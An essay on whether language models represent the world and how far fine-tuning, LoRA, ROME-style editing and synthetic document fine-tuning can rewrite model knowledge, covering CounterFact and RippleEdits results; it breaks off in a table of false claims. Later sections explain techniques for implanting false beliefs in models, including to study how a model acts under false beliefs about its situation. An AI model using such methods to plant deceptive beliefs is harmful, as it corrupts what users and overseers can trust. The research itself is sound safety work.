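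They think language models meet the information condition easily, because the connection can be indirect. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have written and spoken about it. Physicists measured uranium and described it, other writers repeated what they had read, and training a model on these texts adds one more step.

Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or still to come, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that there is a coconut nearby. This is a good reason to expect text to carry noisy information about the world, but it doesn't show that text carries none. The success of probes on dates and places suggests that models pick up a good deal of this information.

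Harnad would object that people who learn about uranium from books have already grounded many other words through their senses. In a later post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model differs substantially from the biological case because it depends completely on other people's contact with the world. But they don't accept that senses alone would solve the problem. Connecting the word "apple" to an image of an apple inside the same system only connects one representation to another, which leaves open what makes the image about apples. Harnad can answer that by grounding he means the ability to pick out real apples, which involves more than an image.

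The information condition isn't enough, because it leaves no room for error. A tree ring narrowed by insects rather than drought is not mistaken. The function condition is meant to supply a standard of correctness. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and reproduced. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Some neurons in the visual cortex exist because they fired in the past when an edge was in view. When one of them fires without an edge, it misrepresents the scene, whether or not anyone interprets the firing.

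According to this theory, learning can create functions within a single lifetime. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat a model's training as the same kind of selection, since it strengthens some internal states and weakens others according to their effects. But it is hard to say which effects count. In pretraining, the immediate standard is whether the model predicted the next token, which concerns only language. If a forum post argues that the Earth is flat, a model that expects further flat-Earth claims gets a lower loss.

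Fine-tuning can add a standard that depends on the world. Suppose a developer asks annotators to prefer accurate answers, and one annotator must choose between 46 and 48 as the number of chromosomes a human cell normally has. The annotator correctly chooses 46, and training strengthens the internal states that made this answer more likely. If those states persist because they carry accurate information about human cells, they acquire the function of carrying it, just as hearts acquired the function of pumping blood. If the model later answered 48, that would be a malfunction and therefore a misrepresentation. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard accuracy as the clearest case, but they think rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness may have similar effects, because whether advice helps or harms somebody also depends on the world.

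Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that fine-tuning, a relatively marginal procedure, should determine whether a system represents the world, when pretraining is what makes these models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressiveness is irrelevant, since many simple organisms have internal states about the world and a complex system might have none.

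That answers the objection as Grindrod puts it, but their account has an awkward consequence, because they restrict the claim to subjects for which preference training has emphasised accuracy. If annotators rated thousands of medical answers and no geographical ones, preference training might give the model states about chromosomes but none about rivers, even if probes could decode information about both equally well. Any content about rivers in the model's states would have to come from pretraining.

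Coelho Mollo and Millière think pretraining may sometimes be enough for a model to represent the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations. A model could memorise the descriptions, but working out the situation and predicting the text from that takes much less capacity. Training should therefore favour internal states that track the situation, and tracking it would be their function. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose internal model of the board helps it predict legal moves.

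They claim less for this argument because ordinary text is much messier than a board game, and the best prediction of it may repeat a popular mistake. They therefore expect pretraining to produce internal states about the world only in limited areas. They also suggest that a prompt can briefly set a task in which success depends on the world, for example by pairing colour names with colour codes. This is "selection" in a looser sense, because the prompt does not change the weights.

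### An annotator who is wrong

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine learning conference ICML, challenges such claims on teleosemantic grounds. The paper argues that a language model's history of selection doesn't connect its representations to the world. In a pretrained model, activation vectors represent co-occurrence statistics, or how often words appear together. Fine-tuning shifts them toward representing human beliefs expressed in texts and annotations, rather than the world itself.

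Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (2026) raises a related doubt about applying teleosemantics to language models. The theory gained credibility by explaining animals that natural selection shaped through feeding and fleeing, where a mistake about the world could be fatal. Language models, however, are selected for whether their language is adequate. In Cojocariu's view, a model is connected to the world only through its human raters.

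We can use the chromosome question to compare the two positions. Suppose an annotator learned from an old textbook that human cells have 48 chromosomes. She tries to reward accuracy, so she prefers the answer 48. Training then strengthens the states that led to this false answer.

Coelho Mollo and Millière can treat this as noise. They don't require a model to be accurate every time, and most annotators would have preferred 46, so the relevant states can still have the function of carrying information about human cells, and 48 is still an error. If fine-tuned states instead represent the beliefs of people in general, 48 is also an error, because nearly everybody with an opinion believes the number is 46. The answer would be correct only if the states represented this annotator's own belief.

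The two positions have different implications when everyone shares the same mistake. Until 1956, biologists believed that humans have 48 chromosomes rather than 46. If a developer could have fine-tuned a model in 1950, every annotator would have rewarded the answer 48, and every textbook would have agreed. A state that indicated 48 would then be wrong if its function were to track chromosomes, but right if its function were to track human belief.

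Both sides use a theory on which a state's function is whatever explains why the state persisted. In 1950, the rewards would have depended on what biologists believed, so they would have changed if biologists had changed their minds, even though human cells stayed the same. This seems to favour the ICML paper's conclusion.

A comparison with frogs might support Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, but the two cases differ. A frog snaps at any small dark thing that moves, including a pellet, yet many philosophers hold that its visual cells represent food, because catching food kept its ancestors alive. In the same way, training might select for facts, with human belief serving only as a sign of them. But a frog gains nothing by swallowing a pellet, whereas a false answer that the annotator believes leads training to strengthen the model's states exactly as a true one would.

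The comparison works better when someone or something checks the answer. If the developer runs a program the model has written and rewards the model only when the output is right, a faulty program gets no reward, even if many people expected it to work. Which states persist then depends on the facts. Annotators who look up their answers are an intermediate case, because their sources may also be wrong. Whether fine-tuning selects states according to facts or people's beliefs therefore depends on how the developer assigns rewards, and a single model may well contain states of both kinds.

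The argument for human belief might also prove too much, since it could apply to people. A biology student in 1950 got good marks for writing that human cells have 48 chromosomes, but nobody would conclude that she was thinking about her teacher's opinions rather than about cells. Perhaps the difference is that she had already grounded other concepts by seeing and handling things, as Harnad requires, or that she intended to learn about cells. If either makes the difference, the history of rewards doesn't fully explain what a state represents. Otherwise, much of what people learn from others would be about other people's beliefs.

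*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) draws a broader conclusion from models' dependence on people. It argues that there is no principled guarantee that a model stands in a representational relation to the world, because models have access to truths about the world only through the people who provide their training data and feedback, and these people can easily distort those truths. There is indeed no such guarantee, but representation doesn't require one. Someone who has learned all her history from propaganda still has beliefs about history, even though many of them are false.

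The probing experiments described earlier can't show whether a model's states track facts or common beliefs, and Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit in their own experiments. Testing the difference would require claims that nearly everybody gets wrong, and a model trained on human text may have no information about those claims beyond the mistaken beliefs.

### Maps that nobody drew

Some philosophers look for content in the structure of a model's states instead of their history. A map of the London Underground represents the network because the lines between the names match the connections between the stations. Similarly, a structural correspondence assigns an internal state to each thing so that relations between the things match relations between the states. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For example, similarity between two colours could correspond to the distance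 between two activation vectors.

Structural correspondences are too common to be enough for representation by themselves. With enough items on each side, there is nearly always some way to pair them that preserves a pattern. Williams, like other defenders of this approach, therefore adds that the system must use the correspondence. It must perform some task with a mechanism that resembles things relevant to the task, and its success must depend on how close the resemblance is.

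The usual example is a rat's place cells, brain cells that each fire mainly when the rat is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places have strong excitatory connections, so the pattern of connections resembles the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain searches this network for the shortest way to a goal while the rat is standing still. A less accurate pattern would produce worse routes, so it is reasonable to say that the pattern represents the surroundings.

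Researchers have found that language models' internal states correspond to colours, places and dates. Williams warns that each correspondence could be a coincidence that has nothing to do with how the model works. Or the states could correspond to some third structure that happens to resemble the world, and this structure could explain the model's success. The circle of the months is a good candidate for the second explanation, since Karkada and colleagues derived it from how often words occur together. The circle corresponds to both the year and the statistics of text about the year, and a model needs only the statistics to predict text.

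The answer then depends on what we take the model's task to be. Success at next-token prediction depends on resemblance to the text, while success at directing a user to the station depends on where the station is. Williams considers it a real empirical possibility that text-only models represent things outside language, provided they perform the right sort of tasks. This brings back the problem that teleosemantics faced. Fine-tuning might matter here too, because it can give a model a new task that uses an existing structure.

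Structure also leaves some content undetermined, as the rotated compass showed. Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle fit the months equally well wherever January is placed. Real models have less symmetrical structures because "January" is also related to "snow" and "resolution", but these words need a connection to the world too.

### Borrowed names

The philosopher Saul Kripke's account of names doesn't require speakers to have an inner map of the world. Parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and each new speaker uses it for the same person. Someone later in this chain can refer to the physicist Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, or even while believing falsehoods. Steffen Koch has applied Kripke's account to language models. On his approach, training on human text makes a model a later link in the chain, so "Feynman" in its output refers to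 Feynman.

But Kripke's speakers intend to use the name as the people before them did, and a model may have no intentions. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, that language models can't plausibly have these intentions, and that deferring to how other people use words is no substitute. Even so, readers could acquire true beliefs from the models' output.

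Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, develop a view they call bibliotechnism, on which a model's text can have meaning even if the model has no intentions. A photocopy of a letter about Paris is about Paris because it derives its meaning from the original, even though the photocopier has no intentions. On this view, a language model is a cultural technology like a library or a printing press. It often produces sentences that nobody has written before, but these can also derive their meaning from the human text in the training data.

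Lederman and Mahowald then raise the novel reference problem, which arises when a model uses a new name for something that its training data never mentioned. For example, a user might upload records of 40 burglaries. The model might infer that one unknown person committed seven of them, name this person "Marlow", and write that Marlow probably works night shifts. The training data mentions other people called Marlow but not this burglar, so the name can't have inherited its reference from that data.

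Perhaps the user supplies the reference by reading the output in a certain way. Lederman and Mahowald consider a different explanation, on which the model itself has beliefs, desires and intentions. Interpretationists in the philosophy of mind hold that a system has such attitudes if attributing them explains its behaviour well. They would consider this a modest conclusion, because a system can have attitudes in this sense without being conscious. Grindrod discusses an intermediate position, based on the work of Gareth Evans, on which models could use existing names meaningfully but couldn't introduce new ones. This position would have to deny that the model could make "Marlow" refer to anyone.

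Inherited reference is a more convincing account of a model's output than of its activations. A photocopy of a text about Paris is also about Paris, but no part of the photocopier represents Paris. So someone could accept that every sentence a chatbot writes is about the world and still hold claim A about its internal states.

### The same weights with different contents

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the importance of history with two thought experiments. In one, an untrained model's random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained model. Both models compute the same activations and give the same answers, but the untrained one has no history of selection, so its states have no functions and represent nothing. In the other, a model that has only been pretrained happens to end up with the same weights as one that has also been fine-tuned. Its states can have whatever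 content pretraining provides, but they lack the content that the other model's states get from fine-tuning.

The two models in each pair perform identical computations, so no probe or patching experiment could distinguish them. Some philosophers see results like this as a reason to reject theories of content that rely on history. Anyone who accepts such a theory must also conclude that weights alone don't determine what a model represents.

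Ordinary fine-tuning can come close to these cases. Suppose a base model already completes "The number of chromosomes in a human cell is" with "46", and an accuracy run confirms this answer many times. The weights and activations may hardly change. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, a state that previously tracked only patterns in text can now be about human cells. On the ICML paper's account, it would now be about what people believe. On either account, a version of claim C that concerns only activations could be true of this run even though the run had changed what the model represents.

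The theories also differ on what happens when a developer fine-tunes a model to place Paris in Italy. If reference comes through a chain of use, "Paris" still refers to the French capital, and the model's new statement is false. If content comes from relations between states, it is less clear that the model is still talking about Paris. If the training is so thorough that "Paris" takes over all the relations that "Rome" had, including those to the Colosseum, the Tiber and the Pope, the model might be using "Paris" as a name for Rome, and "Paris is in Italy" would be true. This second view creates a problem for strong B, because the more completely the developer rewrites what the model associates with Paris, the less reason there is to call the result a false belief about Paris.

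Teleosemantics raises a different problem. If training always rewards the answer "Italy", the states that produce it are doing what training selected them to do. They can misrepresent where Paris is only if they still have the function of tracking its location, perhaps from earlier training. Otherwise the developer has created states with a new function without creating a false belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts, since training may lead a model to track features that people have no words for. It would then be inaccurate to describe the change as replacing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Italy".

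*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces disputes about what these models can do to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. More measurements are unlikely to resolve those disagreements. But experiments can still establish whether fine-tuning changes the information an activation carries and how later layers use it, without first deciding what, if anything, the activation is about.

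## What can a change of weights achieve in principle?

If every change of weights counts as fine-tuning, claim B is trivially true. A developer could train a second model of the same design on texts that all place Paris in Italy, then copy its weights over those of the first. The first model would then be identical to the second and would represent Paris as Italian just as thoroughly. The interesting questions are how far training can move a model from its starting point and what else changes on the way. These can be partly answered mathematically, and the answers differ for outputs and internal values.

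### The best possible result of reward training

For reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, we can calculate exactly what perfect training would produce. Let π₀(x) be the probability of a text x under the original model, π(x) its probability under the fine-tuned model, and r(x) its reward. Training tries to maximise

J(π) = Σₓ π(x) r(x) − β KL(π‖π₀)

where KL(π‖π₀) = Σₓ π(x) log( π(x)/π₀(x) ). The first term of J is the average reward. The KL divergence in the second term measures how far the two distributions are apart. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and β sets its price.

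Without the KL penalty, the best model would always produce the text with the highest reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because giving any probability to a text with a lower reward reduces the average reward.

With the penalty, the best model is less extreme. Consider the distribution

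π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(x) = β log( π*(x)/π₀(x) ) + β log Z. If we put this expression for r(x) into J, the terms with π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimum. Korbak and colleagues derive this for β = 1, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof for any β.

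The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a probability by multiplying it by the strength of the evidence and rescaling. The original model's probabilities are the prior, and exp(r(x)/β) corresponds to the strength of the evidence.

Suppose a text has probability 0.0001 and a reward of 1, all other texts have a reward of 0, and β is 0.1. Multiplying the rewarded text's probability by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026, gives 2.20. The other texts keep their total of 0.9999, so Z is 3.20 and the rewarded text's new probability is 2.20/3.20, or about 0.69. With β = 1, the same reward would raise the probability only to 0.00027. A text with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward.

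In practice, the last step of a language model's computation gives every token at least a tiny probability, so almost no text starts with a probability of exactly zero. A developer could therefore make any target distribution q the optimum by setting the reward to r(x) = β log( q(x)/π₀(x) ). To impose a condition such as "the text contains no swear words", the developer would give a reward of zero to texts that meet it and an enormous penalty to all others. A prompt can only impose the condition that the text contains certain tokens at certain places, while reward training can in principle impose any condition on the whole text.

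As a statement about output distributions, claim B therefore survives the mathematics. Nothing in the formula favours true texts over false ones.

### Why real training falls short of the optimum

A reward can only affect texts the model produces during training. A text with probability 0.0001 has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 samples, but one with probability 10⁻³⁰ almost certainly won't appear. For example, a developer might reward texts that begin with the password to an encrypted file. Checking a password is easy, and the formula assigns the right one a high probability, but the model would have to guess it before training could reinforce it.

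Supervised fine-tuning avoids this search because the developer writes the text. A developer can easily get a model to state that Paris is in Italy by supplying that sentence. But a network may be unable to produce some target distributions with any setting of its weights. Korbak (2024) makes this point in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, which separates choosing a target from approximating it.

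The theory also describes an optimum that most training runs never reach. *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a 2023 report, observes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian account doesn't explain why, in experiments, the average reward grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

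### What the reward leaves open

Suppose a developer rewards every text that opens with "Paris is in Italy", whatever comes next. Ideal training would multiply the probabilities of all these texts by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to each other wouldn't change. The fine-tuned model would open with the false sentence much more often, but continue exactly as the original model would have after the same opening. If the original model tended to follow the sentence with a correction or a joke, the new model would too. The training would make the claim more frequent without making the model infer any of its consequences.

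Real training doesn't work this neatly, because the same weights compute the probabilities of all texts. Raising the probability of one text therefore changes the probabilities of others, including texts that never received a reward. These changes depend on the network and the training procedure as well as on the reward.

A developer might reward a model for answering "Italy" whenever a user asks which country Paris is in. The model might become more likely to write like somebody who is bad at geography, like the author of an alternative history, or like a liar. All three would give the rewarded answer, but they would disagree about where Berlin is and which language Parisians speak. We therefore can't predict from the reward alone how the model will answer questions the developer left out.

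And because training scores only outputs, the reward also leaves open whether the model comes to represent Paris as French or as Italian.

### How much can a small correction change?

LoRA trains only a low-rank correction to each weight matrix, which could limit its ability to rewrite what a model knows. *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Zeng and Lee, 2023) studies what such corrections could do if they were chosen perfectly.

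They began with a network of L layers that each multiply their input by a matrix and do nothing else. The whole network then multiplies its input by the product W_L⋯W₁. Let E be the difference between this product and a target matrix. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output, and each LoRA correction has a rank of at most R. Zeng and Lee proved that the smallest error the corrections can achieve is

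σ_{RL+1}(E)

Here σ₁(E), σ₂(E) and so on are the singular values of E, which measure the strengths of its independent components from largest to smallest. Corrections of rank R in L layers can therefore remove the RL strongest components of the difference. In a network with two layers and vectors of 16 numbers, rank 8 is enough to remove all 16 components, and the error in the paper's experiments fell to nearly zero at that rank.

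They then extended the proof to networks with nonlinear steps. Several layers of the original network imitate one layer of the target, and large constants added in the earlier layers keep the nonlinear steps there from having any effect. LoRA can therefore make a network with random weights exactly match any smaller target network, using about twice as many trainable numbers as the target has weights. For transformers, the architecture behind language models, they proved that LoRA can turn one model into another of the same size if the rank is at least half the length of the activation vectors.

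This result strongly supports claim B, because it means that LoRA can turn a network into any target model, whatever the network has already learned. But the rank it requires is very high. Llama 3.1 8B has activation vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the rank would have to be 2,048. Each correction to a square matrix would then contain 16.8 million trainable numbers, as many as the matrix itself. Smaller ranks are enough if the target is close to the original model. A version of the model that differs only in where it places Paris might be close in this sense, but nobody has measured how close.

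The proofs also make several assumptions:

- The weight matrices are non-singular, which means that they don't discard any information. Random matrices almost always satisfy this.
- Training can also change the biases, the constants that a layer adds.
- The transformers have no skip connections, the links that add a layer's result to what was there before. Real language models do have them.

Above all, Zeng and Lee proved that suitable corrections exist, not that training will find them.

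Another result relevant to claim C is that if a network has random weights and its first layer stays frozen, tuning the later layers almost certainly cannot make it match even a one-layer target. Changing only the readout is therefore less powerful than making small changes throughout the network. This limitation may matter less after pretraining, when the early layers already carry useful information.

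At low ranks, ordinary training of the nonlinear networks gave smaller errors than the corrections constructed in the proof. Zeng and Lee suspect that their construction wastes capacity by matching the target's intermediate values as well as its outputs. If so, matching another model's outputs is easier than matching its representations, and training that scores only outputs does not reward matching the representations too.

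### A layer as a memory

To set an internal value directly, an engineer needs to know which weights produce it. A useful simplification treats the MLP in each layer as a memory. If we leave out the biases, the MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σᵢ φ(x·kᵢ) vᵢ

where x is the incoming vector and φ is a simple nonlinear function that, in many models, turns negative numbers into zero. Each kᵢ is a key that responds to a certain pattern in the input, and each vᵢ is a value that the layer adds to its output when the key responds. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) introduced this interpretation. The number of pairs is typically four times the length of the incoming vector, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), so a layer that receives 4,096 numbers would have about 16,000 of them.

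Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a variant of this idea to edit facts. They gathered all the responses φ(x·kᵢ) into one vector k and treated k as the key. The MLP's second matrix W then returns the value Wk.

To decide which layer to edit, they ran GPT-2 XL, the version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 factual prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They added random noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Then they restored one activation at a time to its original value. Restoring the activation at the last token of the name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average. They also restored the contributions of MLPs and attention separately at the same token, over about ten layers at a time. Restoring the MLP contributions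 recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention contributions recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

### Setting one value exactly

Meng and colleagues' method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), makes the memory return a chosen value v* for a chosen key k* while changing what it returns for other keys as little as possible.

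Let the columns of K be the keys already in use and the columns of V their values. Assume that W is the matrix that brings WK closest to V, measured by the sum of squared errors. It then satisfies

W K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ

ROME looks for a new matrix Ŵ that also minimises this error but must satisfy Ŵk* = v*. The standard method for minimising under a constraint introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

Ŵ K Kᵀ = V Kᵀ + Λ k*ᵀ

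Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V. If we write C for K Kᵀ, which records how often different directions occur among the keys, the result is

Ŵ = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The condition Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ( (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk* )

The change to W is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA correction to a single matrix. But ROME calculates the correction, while LoRA finds it by training.

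Meng and colleagues computed the key, k*, by averaging the subject's key over texts in which different random words came before its name. They found the value, v*, by searching for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when that vector replaces the MLP's output at the end of the name. The search also penalised changes to how the model completes the subject's name followed by "is a", so that the model would still describe a city as a city after the edit. The engineer thus sets the internal value exactly but chooses it by its effect on the output, without needing to know what the numbers in v* mean.

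### What happens to the other keys

The formula also predicts how an edit affects any other key k:

Ŵk = Wk + s (v* − Wk*), where s = (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The number s is the share of the edit that applies to k. It is 1 for the edited key and 0 for a key that doesn't overlap with it.

A memory with keys of two numbers shows the consequences. Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the memory returns every key unchanged. We want the key (0.8, 0.6) to return (0, 1). The required change is (0, 1) − (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.8, 0.4), and the new matrix is

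Ŵ = [ 0.36  −0.48 ; 0.32  1.24 ]

with a semicolon between its rows. It returns exactly (0, 1) for the edited key. The key (−0.6, 0.8) is at right angles to the edited key, so it still returns itself. But (1, 0) has an overlap of 0.8 with the edited key, and it now returns (0.36, 0.32).

We could repair this with a second edit that makes (1, 0) return itself again. The first key would then return about (0.51, 0.74) instead of (0, 1), so the repair would partly undo the original edit.

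ROME reduces such damage by estimating C from a sample of Wikipedia text, which protects the directions that occur most often. Suppose the first direction is so common that C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. The output for the key (1, 0) then changes much less, but the output for the key at right angles to the edited one now changes too.

| Key | Before the edit | After, with both directions equally common | After, with the first direction more common |
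|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6), edited | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.36, 0.32) | (0.85, 0.08) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−1.42, 1.21) |

A stricter remedy is to allow only changes that have no effect at all on a list of protected keys. Such changes lie in what mathematicians call the null space of those keys. A later editing method, AlphaEdit, uses a constraint of this kind. In the example, protecting (1, 0) gives the matrix

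[ 1  −1.33 ; 0  1.67 ]

which satisfies both requirements exactly. The cost falls on (−0.6, 0.8), which now returns (−1.67, 1.33). In two dimensions, fixing the values of two independent keys determines the whole matrix. Real layers have thousands of dimensions and therefore much more room, but a matrix can still only have as many independently chosen values as its keys have dimensions.

Protecting other keys doesn't make the model's knowledge consistent, however. An edit changes other values according to how much their keys overlap with the edited key, not according to what the edit logically implies. Suppose an edit places Paris in Italy. If the key for the Louvre doesn't overlap with the key for Paris, the model still places the Louvre in France. If the key for Lyon does overlap, the value for Lyon may shift towards Italy, even though the edit doesn't imply this. A null-space constraint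 can prevent the change to Lyon, but it can't update the Louvre, and if the Louvre is on the protected list, the constraint ensures that the old answer survives. Although an engineer can set any single value, a consistent alternative geography requires changing every affected value together.

### Do edited facts behave like facts?

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of 21,919 false statements they assembled for the test. For each statement, they checked whether the edited model assigned the false answer a higher probability than the true one, including when they rephrased the prompt. They also checked whether the model still preferred the old answer for similar subjects, for which it should still be right. For comparison, they fine-tuned one layer of the model on each false statement separately, with and without a limit on how far each weight could move.

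| GPT-2 XL on 7,500 false statements | Prefers the false answer | Prefers it after rephrasing | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with limited changes | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning spread the false answer to many other subjects. Limiting the weight changes prevented most of this, but the model then often gave the old answer when the prompt was reworded. ROME largely avoided both problems.

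It also affected what the model wrote freely. After an edit changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he worked with a fellow physician and invented the first vaccine, but it still described Robert Millikan as a physicist. The edit altered these statements about Curie by changing an activation in the middle of the network, one layer's output at his name, which is evidence against the strong form of claim C. The evidence is not decisive, because ROME targets that activation deliberately and ordinary fine-tuning may not.

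Meng and colleagues found that an edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to give a new landmark for Seattle still needs a second edit to name Seattle as the landmark's city. They also warn that an edited model produces made-up but plausible details that nobody intended, such as Curie's vaccine.

A successful edit also doesn't prove that the edited layer is where the model stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, a 2023 paper, points out that such an edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best choice. It also found surprising differences between the places that causal tracing identifies and the places where editing works well. The algebra helps explain this, because the same formula can insert a new value into any layer whose output can still influence the answer. An edit may therefore change the answer while the old representation remains stored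 elsewhere.

### Ripple effects

CounterFact tests whether a model repeats a new fact in other words, but not whether it draws the right conclusions from it. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this, RippleEdits. One of its edits gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The model should then name Prince as Carminowe's sibling and include Carminowe among the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. Its answer to who Prince's mother is should stay the same.

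The researchers counted only successful edits and only questions about facts the model had known before the edit. A wrong answer therefore meant that the model had failed to combine the new fact with its existing knowledge, or that the edit had damaged that knowledge. Besides ROME, they tested MEMIT, which extends ROME to edit many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn the gradient for one fact into a local edit.

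| Accuracy on GPT-2 XL | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequences (Prince is Carminowe's sibling) | 39.1% | 26.5% | 29.0% |
| Facts about the new answer (the professions of Prince's siblings) | 17.0% | 37.9% | 35.3% |
| Facts that lead to the edited subject (the siblings of the label's founder) | 13.6% | 37.7% | 39.1% |
| Facts that should not change (Prince's mother) | 34.4% | 37.6% | 39.1% |

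The models did much better when a question only used another name for the same subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson, answering at least 86.8% correctly in every setting. Averaged over all six kinds of question, accuracy for the three editing methods was between 38% and 66%, depending on the model and the set of facts.

The results in the last row of the table are as bad as the others. After the edit, the model gave wrong answers for about six in ten facts that it had known and that should not have changed. Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 errors from each of three models edited with ROME. The model gave its old answer in only 20–27% of these errors. In the rest, it avoided answering or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. The edits had mostly disrupted related knowledge rather than updating it or leaving it unchanged. This fits the example with overlapping keys, and *Efficiently Quantifying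 and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) likewise attributes ripple effects mainly to correlations between a model's internal vectors.

Popular subjects were the hardest to edit consistently. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, ROME edits gave the right logical consequences in 53.8% of cases for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because popular subjects have more facts connected to them. That supports the idea that a model's other knowledge can make a fact hard to change, even without any direct link to the world. The location of Paris should then be among the hardest city locations to edit consistently.

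When the researchers left the weights alone and began the prompt with "Imagine that", followed by the new fact, a Llama model with 7 billion weights scored 29 points higher on average than it did after ROME had written the fact into a layer. The model could therefore combine the new fact with what it already knew, so part of the failure lies in the editing method. A better way of changing the weights might achieve more.

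These models are now old, and larger ones handled ripple effects better even in 2023, but researchers are still working on the problem. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) optimises an edit together with related facts, and other recent methods use logical rules to pass an edit on to its consequences. All such methods must identify which facts an edit should affect, and for Paris, no engineer could list them all. Alternatively, one can train the model on many texts that take the new claim for granted, so that training determines which weights change.

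## Can training on false documents make a model believe them?

In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook pages and reports that take a false claim for granted, and a developer trains another model to predict them, as pretraining does with real text. An engineer who edits a single fact into one layer has to work out everything else that fact should change, but SDF leaves that to training. Rowan Wang and others described the method on the research blog of the AI company Anthropic in April 2025. Safety researchers use it, for example, to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible falsehoods or to study how a model behaves when given false information about its situation.

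SDF also provides the most direct test of claim B, that fine-tuning can set a model's knowledge to anything. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims and measured their belief depth, meaning how much each one behaved like knowledge from pretraining. Many of the claims passed demanding tests, but the least plausible ones often failed.

### From one claim to 40,000 documents

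The process starts with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false claim is true. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed protections for abortion rights. In the false version, the amendment passes by 52% to 48% thanks to high rural turnout, a six-week abortion ban takes effect, and other states plan similar votes. The description also settles questions that the claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square.

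To turn the description into documents, a language model lists types of document, such as news articles and academic papers, generates ideas for specific documents of each type, and then writes and revises them. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens in total. A pretraining run of one trillion tokens would use 50,000 times as many.

Training on these documents alone makes a model bring up the claim where it doesn't belong. One model that had learned a false history of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when a user asked about careers in health policy. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. The training loss ignores the tag, so the model learns to produce such documents after the tag without learning to start them unprompted.

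They then trained with LoRA, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, a Meta model that had already been post-trained. They normally used corrections of rank 64, but rank one also worked well if the model trained on the documents ten times instead of once. Zeng and Lee's proof needed a rank in the thousands to turn one large model into any other of the same size, so implanting a single claim evidently takes a much smaller change.

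The 24 claims belong to four classes. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data end.

| Class | Example of a false claim | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022 | Reports of the event, but no basic knowledge |
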